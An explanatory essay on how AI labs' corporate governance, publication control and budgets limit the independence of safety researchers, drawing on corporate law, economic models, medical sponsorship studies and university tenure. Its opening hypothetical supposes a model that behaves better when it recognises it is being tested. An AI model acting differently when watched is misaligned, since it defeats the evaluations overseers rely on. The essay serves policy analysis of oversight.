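# Internal governance of AI labs and the independence of safety research from executives

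## What it means for safety research to be independent of executives

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) all employ people to do safety research, which is work to find, measure or reduce the ways an AI system could cause serious harm. These researchers report, through their managers, to executives who are also responsible for revenue. How far the research can be independent of those executives depends on internal governance, meaning the company's rules about who decides what. This matters outside the companies too, because few other organizations can do the research. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), the private sector holds nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and most of the people able to evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies building them.

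Suppose a safety team finds, three weeks before a launch, that the new model behaves better when it can recognise a test. The team wants to publish the finding, but the product managers would then have to explain it to customers or miss the launch date to fix the fault. At many companies, management makes the final decision. *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers*, an undated article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the company's right to stop a paper when doing so serves the company as the de facto policy. Management may have a good reason to refuse, since a paper on how a safeguard fails can help people defeat it, and the team may be wrong. But the person weighing those reasons is often also responsible for the launch date, and outsiders can't tell which consideration decided the matter.

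Whether safety research is independent of executives depends on who holds the decision rights, meaning the recognised power to settle particular questions. An executive who approves every awkward paper leaves researchers as dependent as before, since a successor may approve none. One proposed remedy is shared governance, in which the people who do the research hold defined decision powers alongside managers and the board. Universities, with their tenured posts and elected senates, are the usual model.

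### The layers of a company

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose law sets out their default chain of command. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a board of directors in charge of the company's business and lets the holders of a majority of votes remove directors, ordinarily without cause. The board normally picks the chief executive, who hires and directs everyone else. These default rules give staff no say in choosing anyone above them. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, so a board can meet its legal duty while knowing only what executives tell it about safety.

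Delaware's corporate statute allows other arrangements. A company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) can give some of the board's powers to other people. It can also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. A board may delegate most of its authority on a subject to a committee, but every member of the committee must be a director. On its face, the statute would therefore let a charter give real power to an elected panel of researchers, but the panel could not get that power by becoming a board committee.

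"Shareholders" can also mean a company's own founders. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that the Delaware norm is for boards to favour financial returns when safety and profit conflict, although courts defer enough to business judgement that a safety-minded manager has considerable leeway. The norm is looser for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations.

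Public benefit corporation status mainly changes which interests directors may weigh, and does much less to change who can make them weigh those interests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies their duties unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, roughly the top of the range that NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* gave for Anthropic's planned listing in November 2026, 2% comes to $28 billion. Listing would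 therefore reduce the threshold to $2 million, which a long-serving employee might well meet. That employee would still be suing as an investor, and a researcher who owns no stock has no claim under these provisions if their paper is suppressed.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that benefit status alone does little, because a company can use the public purpose as a pretext. NDTV Profit points out that the status gives Anthropic room to turn down profitable deals on safety grounds. These points are compatible because the law allows such restraint but hardly ever requires it.

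A nonprofit parent goes further, because it changes who chooses the board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation has this power through special voting rights, although it holds only 26% of the equity. Microsoft held about 27% at the time of the change, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. The separation was limited, however, because all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the chief executive sat on both. Anthropic uses a trust that can elect most of its board, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

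Some evidence suggests that companies controlled by a foundation can work. According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein, studies of such firms, which are common in Denmark, generally find that they perform about as well financially as ordinary companies and often take somewhat less risk. Evidence on social harm is scarcer. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also warn that a board that doesn't answer to shareholders is hard to correct when it drifts from its mission.

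All these mechanisms apply to the top of the organization. The parent can replace the board and the board can replace the chief executive, but a safety researcher several levels down still needs a manager's approval to publish.

### Seven levers over research

Executives can steer safety research through ordinary management in at least seven ways, so they seldom have to forbid a line of research.

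| Lever | What executive control looks like | What independence would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Managers assign projects and can end one that becomes awkward | Researchers choose their questions within a remit that executives cannot narrow alone |
| Money and computing power | The team competes for chips with product training and paying customers | The team has a multi-year budget and a guaranteed share of computing power |
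| Hiring and dismissal | Executives hire, promote, set pay and dismiss | Researchers share in appointments, and the company can dismiss them only for stated causes and by a set procedure |
| Publication | Legal, policy and communications staff can delay, change or stop a paper | Researchers decide, and the company can remove only narrow categories of secrets, by a deadline |
| Access to models and information | Managers choose who sees unreleased models, training records and incident reports | Researchers have a standing right to test any model and read the relevant records |
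| Release decisions | The chief executive weighs the safety finding against the launch and decides | A body outside the product chain must agree, or can stop the launch |
| Contact with outsiders | Staff need permission to discuss their concerns outside the company | Staff can speak to directors, regulators and outside evaluators without permission or penalty |

The levers overlap, since control over publication can also affect which projects researchers start. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and commented mostly on how the work would look. People who expected a refusal saw little point in starting a project. This is one person's account, and it doesn't indicate how much work was never done as a result. But the mechanism is plausible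 and doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. A count of blocked papers would also understate the control, perhaps badly, because it would leave out the projects that people never started.

Safety research competes with commercial work for computing power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers if it fails to direct its computing power effectively across its workloads. Those workloads include safety experiments. In a small example from NDTV Profit, keeping an older model running, which Anthropic might do for safety research, uses capacity that it could sell.

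The evidence on contact with outsiders is more impressionistic. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, writes that interviews about extinction risk tend to feature former lab employees. He attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current staff, and sometimes to a lack of permission.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. A larger company can meet the Code's standard partly by having a senior executive who does not also run research or products monitor risk. This protects the monitor from the product managers but not from the chief executive,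 because the monitor is still part of executive management.

The Code is softer on the other levers. It mentions "sufficient independence" for risk staff and a ban on retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities only as examples of a healthy risk culture. Its commitment on responsibilities has no rule about who picks research questions or approves papers. For releases, the Code requires signatories to base go/no-go decisions on whether the risks are acceptable (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025), but the company still makes the decision.

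Protecting safety research from one form of executive control can fail if executives keep another. Freedom to publish is of little use to a team without access to the new model, and a guaranteed budget does little to protect researchers who can lose their jobs over a result.

### Kinds of power

Companies give similar names (council, committee, advisory group) to bodies with very different powers. The weakest of these powers is a right to information. For example, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board, it also made him an observer on the operating company's board, where he can follow the directors' business but cannot vote.

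An advisory body makes recommendations that executives can reject, even if they are required to consult it. For example, a staff panel might recommend delaying a product by a month, and the chief executive might read the recommendation and still ship on time. Advice has more force when it becomes public, because executives who overrule it then face consequences.

A body with a power of consent can block a project by doing nothing, while a body with a veto has to act to stop it. A university ethics board has a power of consent over experiments on people, which cannot start until the board approves them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the Foundation, has a veto. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. To use a veto, a body has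 to notice the problem in time, which takes staff and information. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff.

The most far-reaching power is the power to appoint and remove people, such as the OpenAI Foundation's power over the operating company's directors. But it is poorly suited to a dispute over publishing a single paper, because replacing a board is drastic.

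Whoever grants a power can usually take it back, so where a power comes from matters as much as what kind of power it is. A chief executive can cancel a veto that exists only in company policy, but removing one from the company's charter normally takes a shareholder vote.

### Findings and products

Research independence concerns what researchers study and report, and a body can have it without having authority over what the company releases, or the reverse. A tenured professor can publish a damning evaluation of a model but cannot keep it off the market. A directors' committee may be able to halt a launch but get all its information from staff whom the executives hire, pay and can dismiss.

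Authority and independence are separate questions for government bodies too. Hatheway criticised a White House plan to vet new models because the review would not necessarily lead to anyone blocking a release. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts the small federal centre that tests AI models, which has stopped publishing its research, with the car safety regulator, which crashes vehicles, publishes the data and sets the standards. The AI centre has little authority because it works through voluntary agreements with developers, and its independence is in doubt because, according to former officials, its staff now report informally to a White House office.

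The case for independent research seems easier to make than the case for giving researchers authority over products. Safety researchers have a claim to judge whether an experiment was sound, but no special claim to judge everything a release decision involves, including customers, benefits, legal duties and competitors' behaviour. It would be consistent for a company to protect their findings while leaving the release decision to its executives or board. The objection is that a finding nobody must act on may change nothing. But if a bad result automatically stops a launch, executives have much more reason to influence the result, so giving researchers this authority without protecting their research could make the findings less reliable.

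### What the cases have to test

Commercial pressure is the influence of revenue, investors, rivals and share value on decisions about research and release. Financial Express reports that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion by the end of September 2026, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue must help pay for this, and a stock market listing adds a public share price that bad news can lower. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies said that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

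Researchers feel this pressure too. Many own shares in their employer, and those who care most about safety may still believe that a cautious company does more good by staying ahead of its competitors. Electing them to a committee does not remove either motive. The cases can test whether a body of researchers with real power over research, elected or otherwise protected, can uphold its decisions when a finding threatens to cost the company money. They can also show which of the seven levers executives still hold when it tries.

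## How universities and companies reward research differently

Universities mostly let scientists choose their own questions, and companies mostly don't. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) presents an economic model that treats this as a difference in decision rights. In the model, a university makes a binding promise to leave scientists in control of what they study and how. A company can't make that promise, because its owner can always overrule the scientist later. The model still favours direction over academic freedom for a good deal of research.

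### A chain of research stages

In the model, an idea goes through *k* stages of research. Each stage has to succeed before the next can begin, and only success at the last one yields a product, worth *V*. At every stage, a scientist can follow a "practical" strategy, which moves the idea forward with probability *p*, or an "alternative" strategy, which never does. Scientists find out which strategy they would enjoy more only after looking closely at the problem, and the probability that it is the practical one is *α*.

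Wages follow from these preferences. A scientist who will always be free to choose a strategy accepts *R*, the pay available in another profession. Having to follow the less enjoyable strategy is a burden equivalent to losing *z* in pay. A company always insists on the practical strategy, which the scientist will dislike with probability 1 − *α*, so it has to pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*.

With one scientist at work on the final stage, the expected payoffs are:

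- with direction, *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*
- with freedom, *αpV* − *R*

Direction therefore raises expected value by (1 − *α*)*pV* and wages by (1 − *α*)*z*. The factor 1 − *α* cancels, so direction is profitable if *pV* > *z*. This condition doesn't depend on how often free scientists would choose work other than what the owner wants. If they would do so often, direction gains the owner more, but the scientists also demand more money to accept it.

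The same rule holds at earlier stages, except that the prize is the value of the project once that stage has succeeded. This value is lower the further the project is from the market, because the remaining stages may fail and each costs wages. It is therefore better to give researchers freedom at early stages and direct their work at later ones, and Aghion and colleagues prove that the reverse order is never best. They also show that a line of research with enough stages would never get started if companies had to do all of it.

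One example is a drug worth $10 billion that takes ten stages to develop. If success at the first stage leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing, that success is worth about $10 million. At that stage, it matters whether a scientist costs $200,000 a year or $100,000. At the tenth stage, the salary hardly matters, and the owner mainly wants everyone working on the drug.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule at a single stage. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5, a free scientist has a 0.6 chance of picking the owner's preferred line, and wages are 1 for a free scientist and 2 for a directed one. The wage gap of 1 equals 0.4 × *z*, so *z* is 2.5. The owner then gains from directing the scientist only if half the prize exceeds 2.5, so the prize must exceed 5.

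| Prize | Payoff with direction (0.5 × prize − 2) | Payoff with freedom (0.3 × prize − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 | −0.25 | 0.05 |

If the project has two stages left and a final prize of 12, the owner directs the last stage, which is worth 4. Success in the earlier stage is therefore worth 4, so a directed scientist would only break even there, while a free one would still bring in 0.2.

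### Why a company's promise of freedom is weak

Some companies do give researchers freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. In their model, a manager has to put effort into learning enough about a project to direct it, and the scientist decides whenever the manager hasn't learned enough. Managers have more reason to make that effort when success is worth more, so researchers' freedom shrinks as their work gets closer to a product, even if the formal rules stay the same.

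Scientists can't fully protect themselves from having their research redirected by negotiating higher pay, because they agree on pay before the manager decides how closely to examine their projects. Aghion and colleagues suggest that universities can keep a promise to let scientists direct their own work because they are nonprofits. A dean whose pay doesn't depend on profits has little reason to study a professor's project closely enough to redirect it, and tenure makes the professor hard to remove.

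This part of the model seems most relevant to AI companies. A lab may tolerate odd projects for years, but that is weak evidence of how its managers will behave when one of those projects produces a finding that affects a launch. A company that set up a protected body of researchers would be trying to make the same promise a university makes, but its managers would have much stronger reasons to break it.

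### When the public gains and the owner doesn't

So far *V* has represented both the value to the owner and the value to society, so an owner who directs scientists towards *V* also directs them towards what society wants. Much safety research doesn't fit this assumption. For example, a method for detecting deception in AI models could help every developer and everyone their models affect, while earning little for the company that paid for it.

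The older economic case for public research funding, which Aghion and colleagues trace to Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, is that companies underinvest in ideas whose value they can't capture. Aghion and colleagues deliberately leave this problem out of their model. They point out that it explains why someone should subsidise such research, but less clearly why the work should happen in a university.

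An extension of their model comes close to the safety case. In it, the alternative strategy can also produce a valuable new idea that opens up further lines of research. Directing researchers is then justified only if *pV* exceeds *z* plus the expected value of those new lines, rather than just *z*. The company ignores the new lines because they are too far from the market to justify its higher wages.

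A safety finding can take the place of the new lines. In the final stage with a prize of 12, if the alternative strategy has a 0.5 chance of producing a safety finding worth 30 to the public and nothing to the owner, a directed scientist yields 4, all of it for the owner. A free scientist yields the same 2.6 for the owner as before, plus 0.4 × 0.5 × 30 = 6 for the public, for a total of 8.6. Society would do better with freedom, but the owner chooses direction because 4 is more than 2.6. If the finding would also delay a launch, the owner has an even stronger reason to keep the scientist away from it.

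This result depends heavily on what free scientists like to work on. If they prefer elegant puzzles with no bearing on safety, the extra 6 disappears, so freedom helps only where researchers want to do the safety work.

A second complication is that testing a finished AI model before release is late-stage work. The task is fairly well defined, the stakes are high, and a team that strays from the task does real damage. The economic model therefore implies that someone should direct the testing, but at an AI company that person usually gains from the launch. The economic model supports something like academic freedom for exploratory research, but I read it as supporting pre-release testing directed by someone who doesn't stand to gain from the launch.

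### What scientists give up for freedom

The model assumes that scientists will take less money in return for more freedom. Comparing salaries across jobs is a poor test of this, because the most able researchers may get both more money and more freedom. Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by collecting multiple job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologists. For a given person, jobs with more science paid less, even among offers from non-university employers. The pattern does not hold up without comparing offers made to the same person. Aghion and colleagues put the discount at roughly 20 to 30% of salary for jobs that let scientists pursue some of their own research or encourage them to publish.

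Stern's method covers only people who would consider both kinds of job so, as Aghion and colleagues point out, it misses anyone who would refuse to work for a company at any wage. Other differences between people can make scientists seem to give up more pay for freedom than they do. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) found that the pay gap between universities and industry narrows from 28% to 13% after allowing for personal characteristics and for who chooses which career.

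Scientists also vary a great deal in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for virtually any amount of money, but among those most likely to seek research jobs in industry, over a third would give it up without extra pay. People who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society required more pay to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money required less. These are survey answers, and people may behave differently when they have a real offer.

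Because scientists differ in how much they care about publishing, a company can restrict publication cheaply by hiring people who don't mind. Sauermann and Roach drew this conclusion in *The Price of Silence*, from an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists. They also found that abler scientists tended to care more about publishing, so a secretive company may end up with weaker staff. Preferences also differ before anyone is hired. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for academic science and cared more about salary and access to resources.

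None of these studies covers AI safety researchers. Many of these researchers took up the work to benefit society, which might make them likely to insist on the right to publish. But a researcher who thinks the benefit comes from fixing the company's own models may not much mind if the paper never appears.

### What sponsorship does to findings

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a study's funder has a stake in the result. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

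| Outcome, company-sponsored against other studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Harms results favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

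A risk ratio of 1.27 means that company-sponsored studies produced a favourable result 27% more often than other studies. The figure for harms is the closest comparison here to AI safety research, but it is very weak evidence because it comes from four papers and its interval is wide enough to include a large bias in either direction. Cochrane rates the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

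The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies randomised patients and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), so a reviewer who looked only at the methods would probably have missed the problem.

These ratios can't establish that sponsorship caused the favourable results. A company might mainly fund trials of drugs it has good reason to believe in, or test its drug against a weak competitor. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies do both. To better isolate the effect of sponsorship, Oostrom compared trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that tested exactly the same set of drugs but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor, for example, came out ahead of Prozac in 12 of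 the 14 trials funded by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of this difference arose because trials with results favorable to the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and it shrank once Oostrom added the unpublished trials. Differences in dose, trial length or patients explained little of it, although Oostrom could check only the features that trial reports record.

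An AI company could produce the same distortion without publishing a single incorrect number if it ran ten evaluations and published only the six that made its model look good. Of the seven levers over research, publication may therefore matter most for the accuracy of what outsiders read. Rules may also change what gets published. From 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and Oostrom finds a smaller sponsorship effect after that date, as well as among registered trials. Attitudes to openness were changing in the same years, so the decline can't be attributed entirely to registration.

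The problem persists. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of industry-funded trials that also had other funders. This comparison has the same weakness as Cochrane's, because the two groups of trials may have tested different kinds of treatment.

### Who publishes AI safety research

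Safety has grown quickly as an academic subject. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers at leading machine learning and AI ethics conferences in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers. By 2025 there were 1,282, or 6.4%, and safety had narrowly overtaken AI ethics. Across AI research as a whole, companies directly fund only a small share of conference papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share at top AI conferences reached 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Conference counts understate companies' role because companies also publish research on their own websites.

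Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included those websites in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers were written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The study classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, a broader category than safety research as used here because it includes subjects such as bias. After credit was divided among co-authors, the universities had published more than twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, but the companies' papers had far more influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the universities.

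Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. The universities had 53 papers on misinformation, and the companies had 8. Strauss and colleagues also searched for a wider set of high-stakes subjects, including persuasion, medicine, finance and legal liability, which accounted for 4% of the companies' papers. They attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to a concern with existential risk.

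The evidence for the commercial explanation is suggestive at best. The same subjects made up only 6% of the universities' papers, so most academics were neglecting them too. The counts are also rough, because an AI model sorted the papers into categories and the search for high-stakes subjects relied on keywords in titles and abstracts. Companies may also have studied some of these subjects without publishing the work, which a count of published papers would miss. Strauss and colleagues find some sign of a general fall in publication between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. They suggest that competition and the company's shift towards products may explain it.

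Lack of access probably explains part of the neglect in universities. Companies hold the usage records, safety incident reports and training data for their models. Strauss and colleagues write that academics who get access through a partnership typically need the company's approval to publish. Even a tenured professor may therefore not control whether the work is published.

The private sector's large lead in computing power is probably growing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is increasing about fourfold each year. Hardly any university budget grows that fast. But a company's safety team doesn't automatically benefit from this spending. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Her estimate depends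 a lot on which jobs count as safety work.

AI companies often give researchers shares, so their pay differs from university pay in kind as well as amount. In terms of the model, a share of the prize makes scientists more likely to prefer the owner's line of research, even if no manager tells them to. Owning shares can also affect whom they support in a dispute over who runs the company, as it may have in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

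### The case for company research

University rewards distort safety research too. Academics advance by publishing new results, collecting citations and winning grants. Running the same careful test on every new model would be useful to the public but is unlikely to advance anyone's career. Aghion and colleagues raise the possibility that rewards based on citations encourage fads. A grant committee can also narrow a research agenda much as a manager can, although it usually can't stop a finished paper.

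Companies often profit from safety work. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research, which trains a model to behave as its developers and users intend, helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. They also found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. A company's interests overlap with the public's in this kind of research, so letting the company direct it may work well.

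Companies also need accurate findings for their own decisions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal research on a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, found the opposite of the usual pattern in human trials. A plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if it overestimates how well the drug works in animals. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, though this difference could be due to chance.

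Accidents are also expensive. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over claims that its products encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The risk of such a lawsuit gives a company good reason to look for faults before its customers find them, but also a reason to keep the results private, because a published paper can become evidence for the plaintiffs.

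## University faculties: tenure and elected senates

American universities protect researchers from administrators mainly through tenure and elected senates. A tenured academic's post has no end date, and the university can remove them only for cause after a hearing, or in a financial emergency. A faculty senate is an elected body through which teachers and researchers share in governing the university. Together, tenure and senates support the promise of research freedom with rules that still apply when a new president takes office.

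Professors did not always have tenure. *Faculty Privilege* (Masten, 2024), a draft study of how American professors gained their powers, describes "indefinite" posts that a board could end at will. The historian Walter Metzger found 68 dismissals of professors with such posts between 1860 and 1914, 62 of them without a hearing. After a series of controversial firings, professors founded the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) in 1915.

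Its founders accepted that a university sometimes has good reason to remove a professor, but they worried that a board could use a legitimate reason, such as incompetence, as a pretext for punishing an opinion. They proposed that each university state its own grounds for dismissal in advance, and that other academics judge whether a case met them.

### The 1940 and 1966 statements

Modern tenure rules come largely from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the AAUP agreed on with an association of colleges. The Statement limits a new academic's probation to seven years, and the university must tell them at least a year before probation ends whether it will keep them. After probation, the university can dismiss them only for adequate cause or because of a genuine financial emergency. The protection also covers researchers who don't teach.

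The AAUP's 1966 *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities* divides power over the whole institution and gives the faculty "primary responsibility" for teaching, research and faculty status, which includes appointments, promotions, tenure and dismissals. The governing board keeps final authority, but on these subjects it should overrule the faculty only in exceptional circumstances and should give its reasons. The AAUP drafted the text with national associations of colleges and of governing boards, but only the AAUP adopted it as policy. The other two associations commended it to their members.

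Each statement binds a university only as far as the university writes it into its regulations or contracts, because neither is a law. Many universities were slow to do so. Masten cites a 1955 survey of 80 colleges and universities in which tenure was almost universal, but only 26 required the faculty to act on tenure recommendations and only 13 let a rejected candidate appeal to a faculty body. Masten argues that tenure offered little security until professors gained authority over these decisions. If a company promised to dismiss safety researchers only "for cause" but let its executives decide what counts as cause, the researchers would have roughly the same weak protection that tenure gave professors in the early twentieth century.

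### How a dispute moves through the system

Suppose a tenured toxicologist reports that a pesticide harms farm workers. Its manufacturer is a major donor, and the university's president wants the toxicologist gone. At a university that follows the AAUP's rules, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The president puts specific charges in writing. Something the toxicologist said in public as a citizen can't be a ground for dismissal unless it clearly shows unfitness for the job.
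2. The toxicologist normally keeps working. The president can suspend a professor during the case only if staying on threatens immediate harm, and ordinarily has to keep paying them.
3. A committee of professors holds a hearing. The toxicologist can answer the charges and bring an adviser, and both sides get a full transcript. If the charge is incompetence, other scholars testify about the quality of the work.
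4. The committee's judgement goes to the president and the board, who should accept it except in rare instances and for compelling reasons, stated in detail. The faculty should have a chance to reply before the matter closes.
5. The board makes the final decision. If it dismisses the toxicologist for anything short of serious moral wrongdoing, it owes at least a year's salary.

The board can still win, but the president has to make the case to people whose jobs don't depend on the donor, and if the board overrules them, it has to do so on the record. After that, the toxicologist can sue if the university has broken its contract, and the AAUP can investigate and publish its findings.

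A dispute over a line of research seldom reaches a hearing, because the university has quieter ways to discourage the work. The dean has no recognised right to order a tenured professor to drop a subject, and under the 1966 statement an attempt to do so would require exceptional circumstances and stated reasons. But the dean can give the laboratory's space to someone else or decline to replace a colleague who retires. The faculty has only a say in the budget, alongside the president and the board, and under the statement budgets may limit how far a university follows faculty advice.

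Outside grants make professors less dependent on their university for research money. A professor whose dean won't pay for a project can apply to a public agency, where other scientists usually assess the proposal, and can often take the grant to another university. A safety researcher who needs an unreleased model and thousands of chips has almost nowhere else to apply.

Professors have little power at the top of the university either. They take part in the search for a president, but the board makes the appointment. Professors also hold few board seats. According to an article published by the AAUP, faculty members made up an average of 7.1% of the membership on boards that included them.

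Researchers on probation have the least protection. They formally have the same academic freedom as their tenured colleagues, but the university can decline to keep them without proving cause. Tenured colleagues usually have the main say in that decision, so a researcher on probation may have more reason to fear the department than the president. Peer control therefore protects work that administrators dislike much better than work that other faculty dislike.

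### Whether faculty power improves universities

Economists have often been sceptical of faculty power. McCormick and Meiners (1988), in *University Governance*, argued that professors who control a university can run it for their own benefit, since they don't own it or bear the full consequences of bad decisions. They found that institutions where the faculty controlled more decisions tended to perform worse. The data came from a 1970 AAUP survey that recorded how much say professors had over 31 kinds of decision, from appointments to building plans.

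In *Faculty participation in university governance and the effects on university performance*, William Brown (2001) found that universities performed better where faculty had more control over academic matters, such as appointments and the curriculum, but worse where faculty had more control over the management of the organisation. An overall score for faculty power therefore combines two opposite associations. The findings fit the division in the 1966 statement fairly well, and they suggest that a panel of safety researchers would be better at choosing colleagues and research questions than at running a company's budget. Unfortunately, the budget is also what an administrator can most easily use against them.

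These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A university with excellent researchers may find it easy to trust them with appointments, and may have to offer them that power to keep them. Masten tries to address this by estimating how much each kind of university would have published under the opposite arrangement. By these estimates, universities that had given professors authority over personnel by 1970 published more as a result, while those that had left it with administrators would have published less if they had given it to professors. Faculty authority therefore seems to have suited universities where research was central, and would have been a mistake elsewhere. In 2001, universities with more faculty authority still published more, but Masten found no evidence that the authority was the cause.

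Masten also offers an explanation for tenure that applies to companies. A scholar's value to other employers depends on published research. If an administrator asks the scholar to spend two years on other duties and promises a later reward, the scholar becomes less employable elsewhere by agreeing. The administrator can then break the promise, and the scholar will find it harder to leave. The same could happen to a safety researcher who spends two years on internal tests that the company never publishes.

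None of this research measures what matters most for safety work, which is whether a university with a strong faculty is more likely to let a damaging finding come out. Publication counts and academic standing don't show that. Individual disputes over commercial money are better evidence, although the famous ones are famous partly because something went wrong.

### Novartis at Berkeley

In 1998 the University of California, Berkeley, agreed to a partnership between its Department of Plant and Microbial Biology and Novartis, a Swiss life sciences company. Todd La Porte, a political scientist who chaired the academic senate's research committee at the time, wrote in *Diluting Public Patrimony or Inventive Response to Increasing Knowledge Asymmetries* (1999) that the department needed money because state support had fallen. He wrote that it also needed data, because a handful of companies held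 so much of the important information on crop genomes that the department doubted it could still give its graduate students a first-rate education.

The dean invited five companies to bid, and rejected four of the offers as predatory. Novartis promised $25 million over five years, about a third of which would go to overheads such as renovation and graduate programmes. That left about $3.3 million a year for research. Novartis would also give participating researchers confidential access to its genome database. In return, it got the first right to negotiate for roughly 30% of the discoveries, and could delay publication by up to 120 days to review the work. Of the department's 33 members, 30 signed up.

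Two committees ran the partnership. On the research committee, which divided up the money, three professors from the department outnumbered two Novartis executives. The advisory committee, which oversaw the whole relationship, had three seats each for the university and Novartis. The university's seats went to the vice chancellor for research, the dean and one professor. The vice chancellor and the dean had largely arranged the deal. The professor was originally going to come from the dean's college, but the senate insisted on someone with no connection to the work.

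That seat was the main change the senate obtained. The dean had negotiated over the summer and consulted the senate in early autumn, after the terms were settled. La Porte's committee passed on many questions from worried colleagues, and La Porte found the administration's answers "defensive and evasive". The senate then postponed its judgment for five years, treated the partnership as an experiment and arranged for outsiders to study it.

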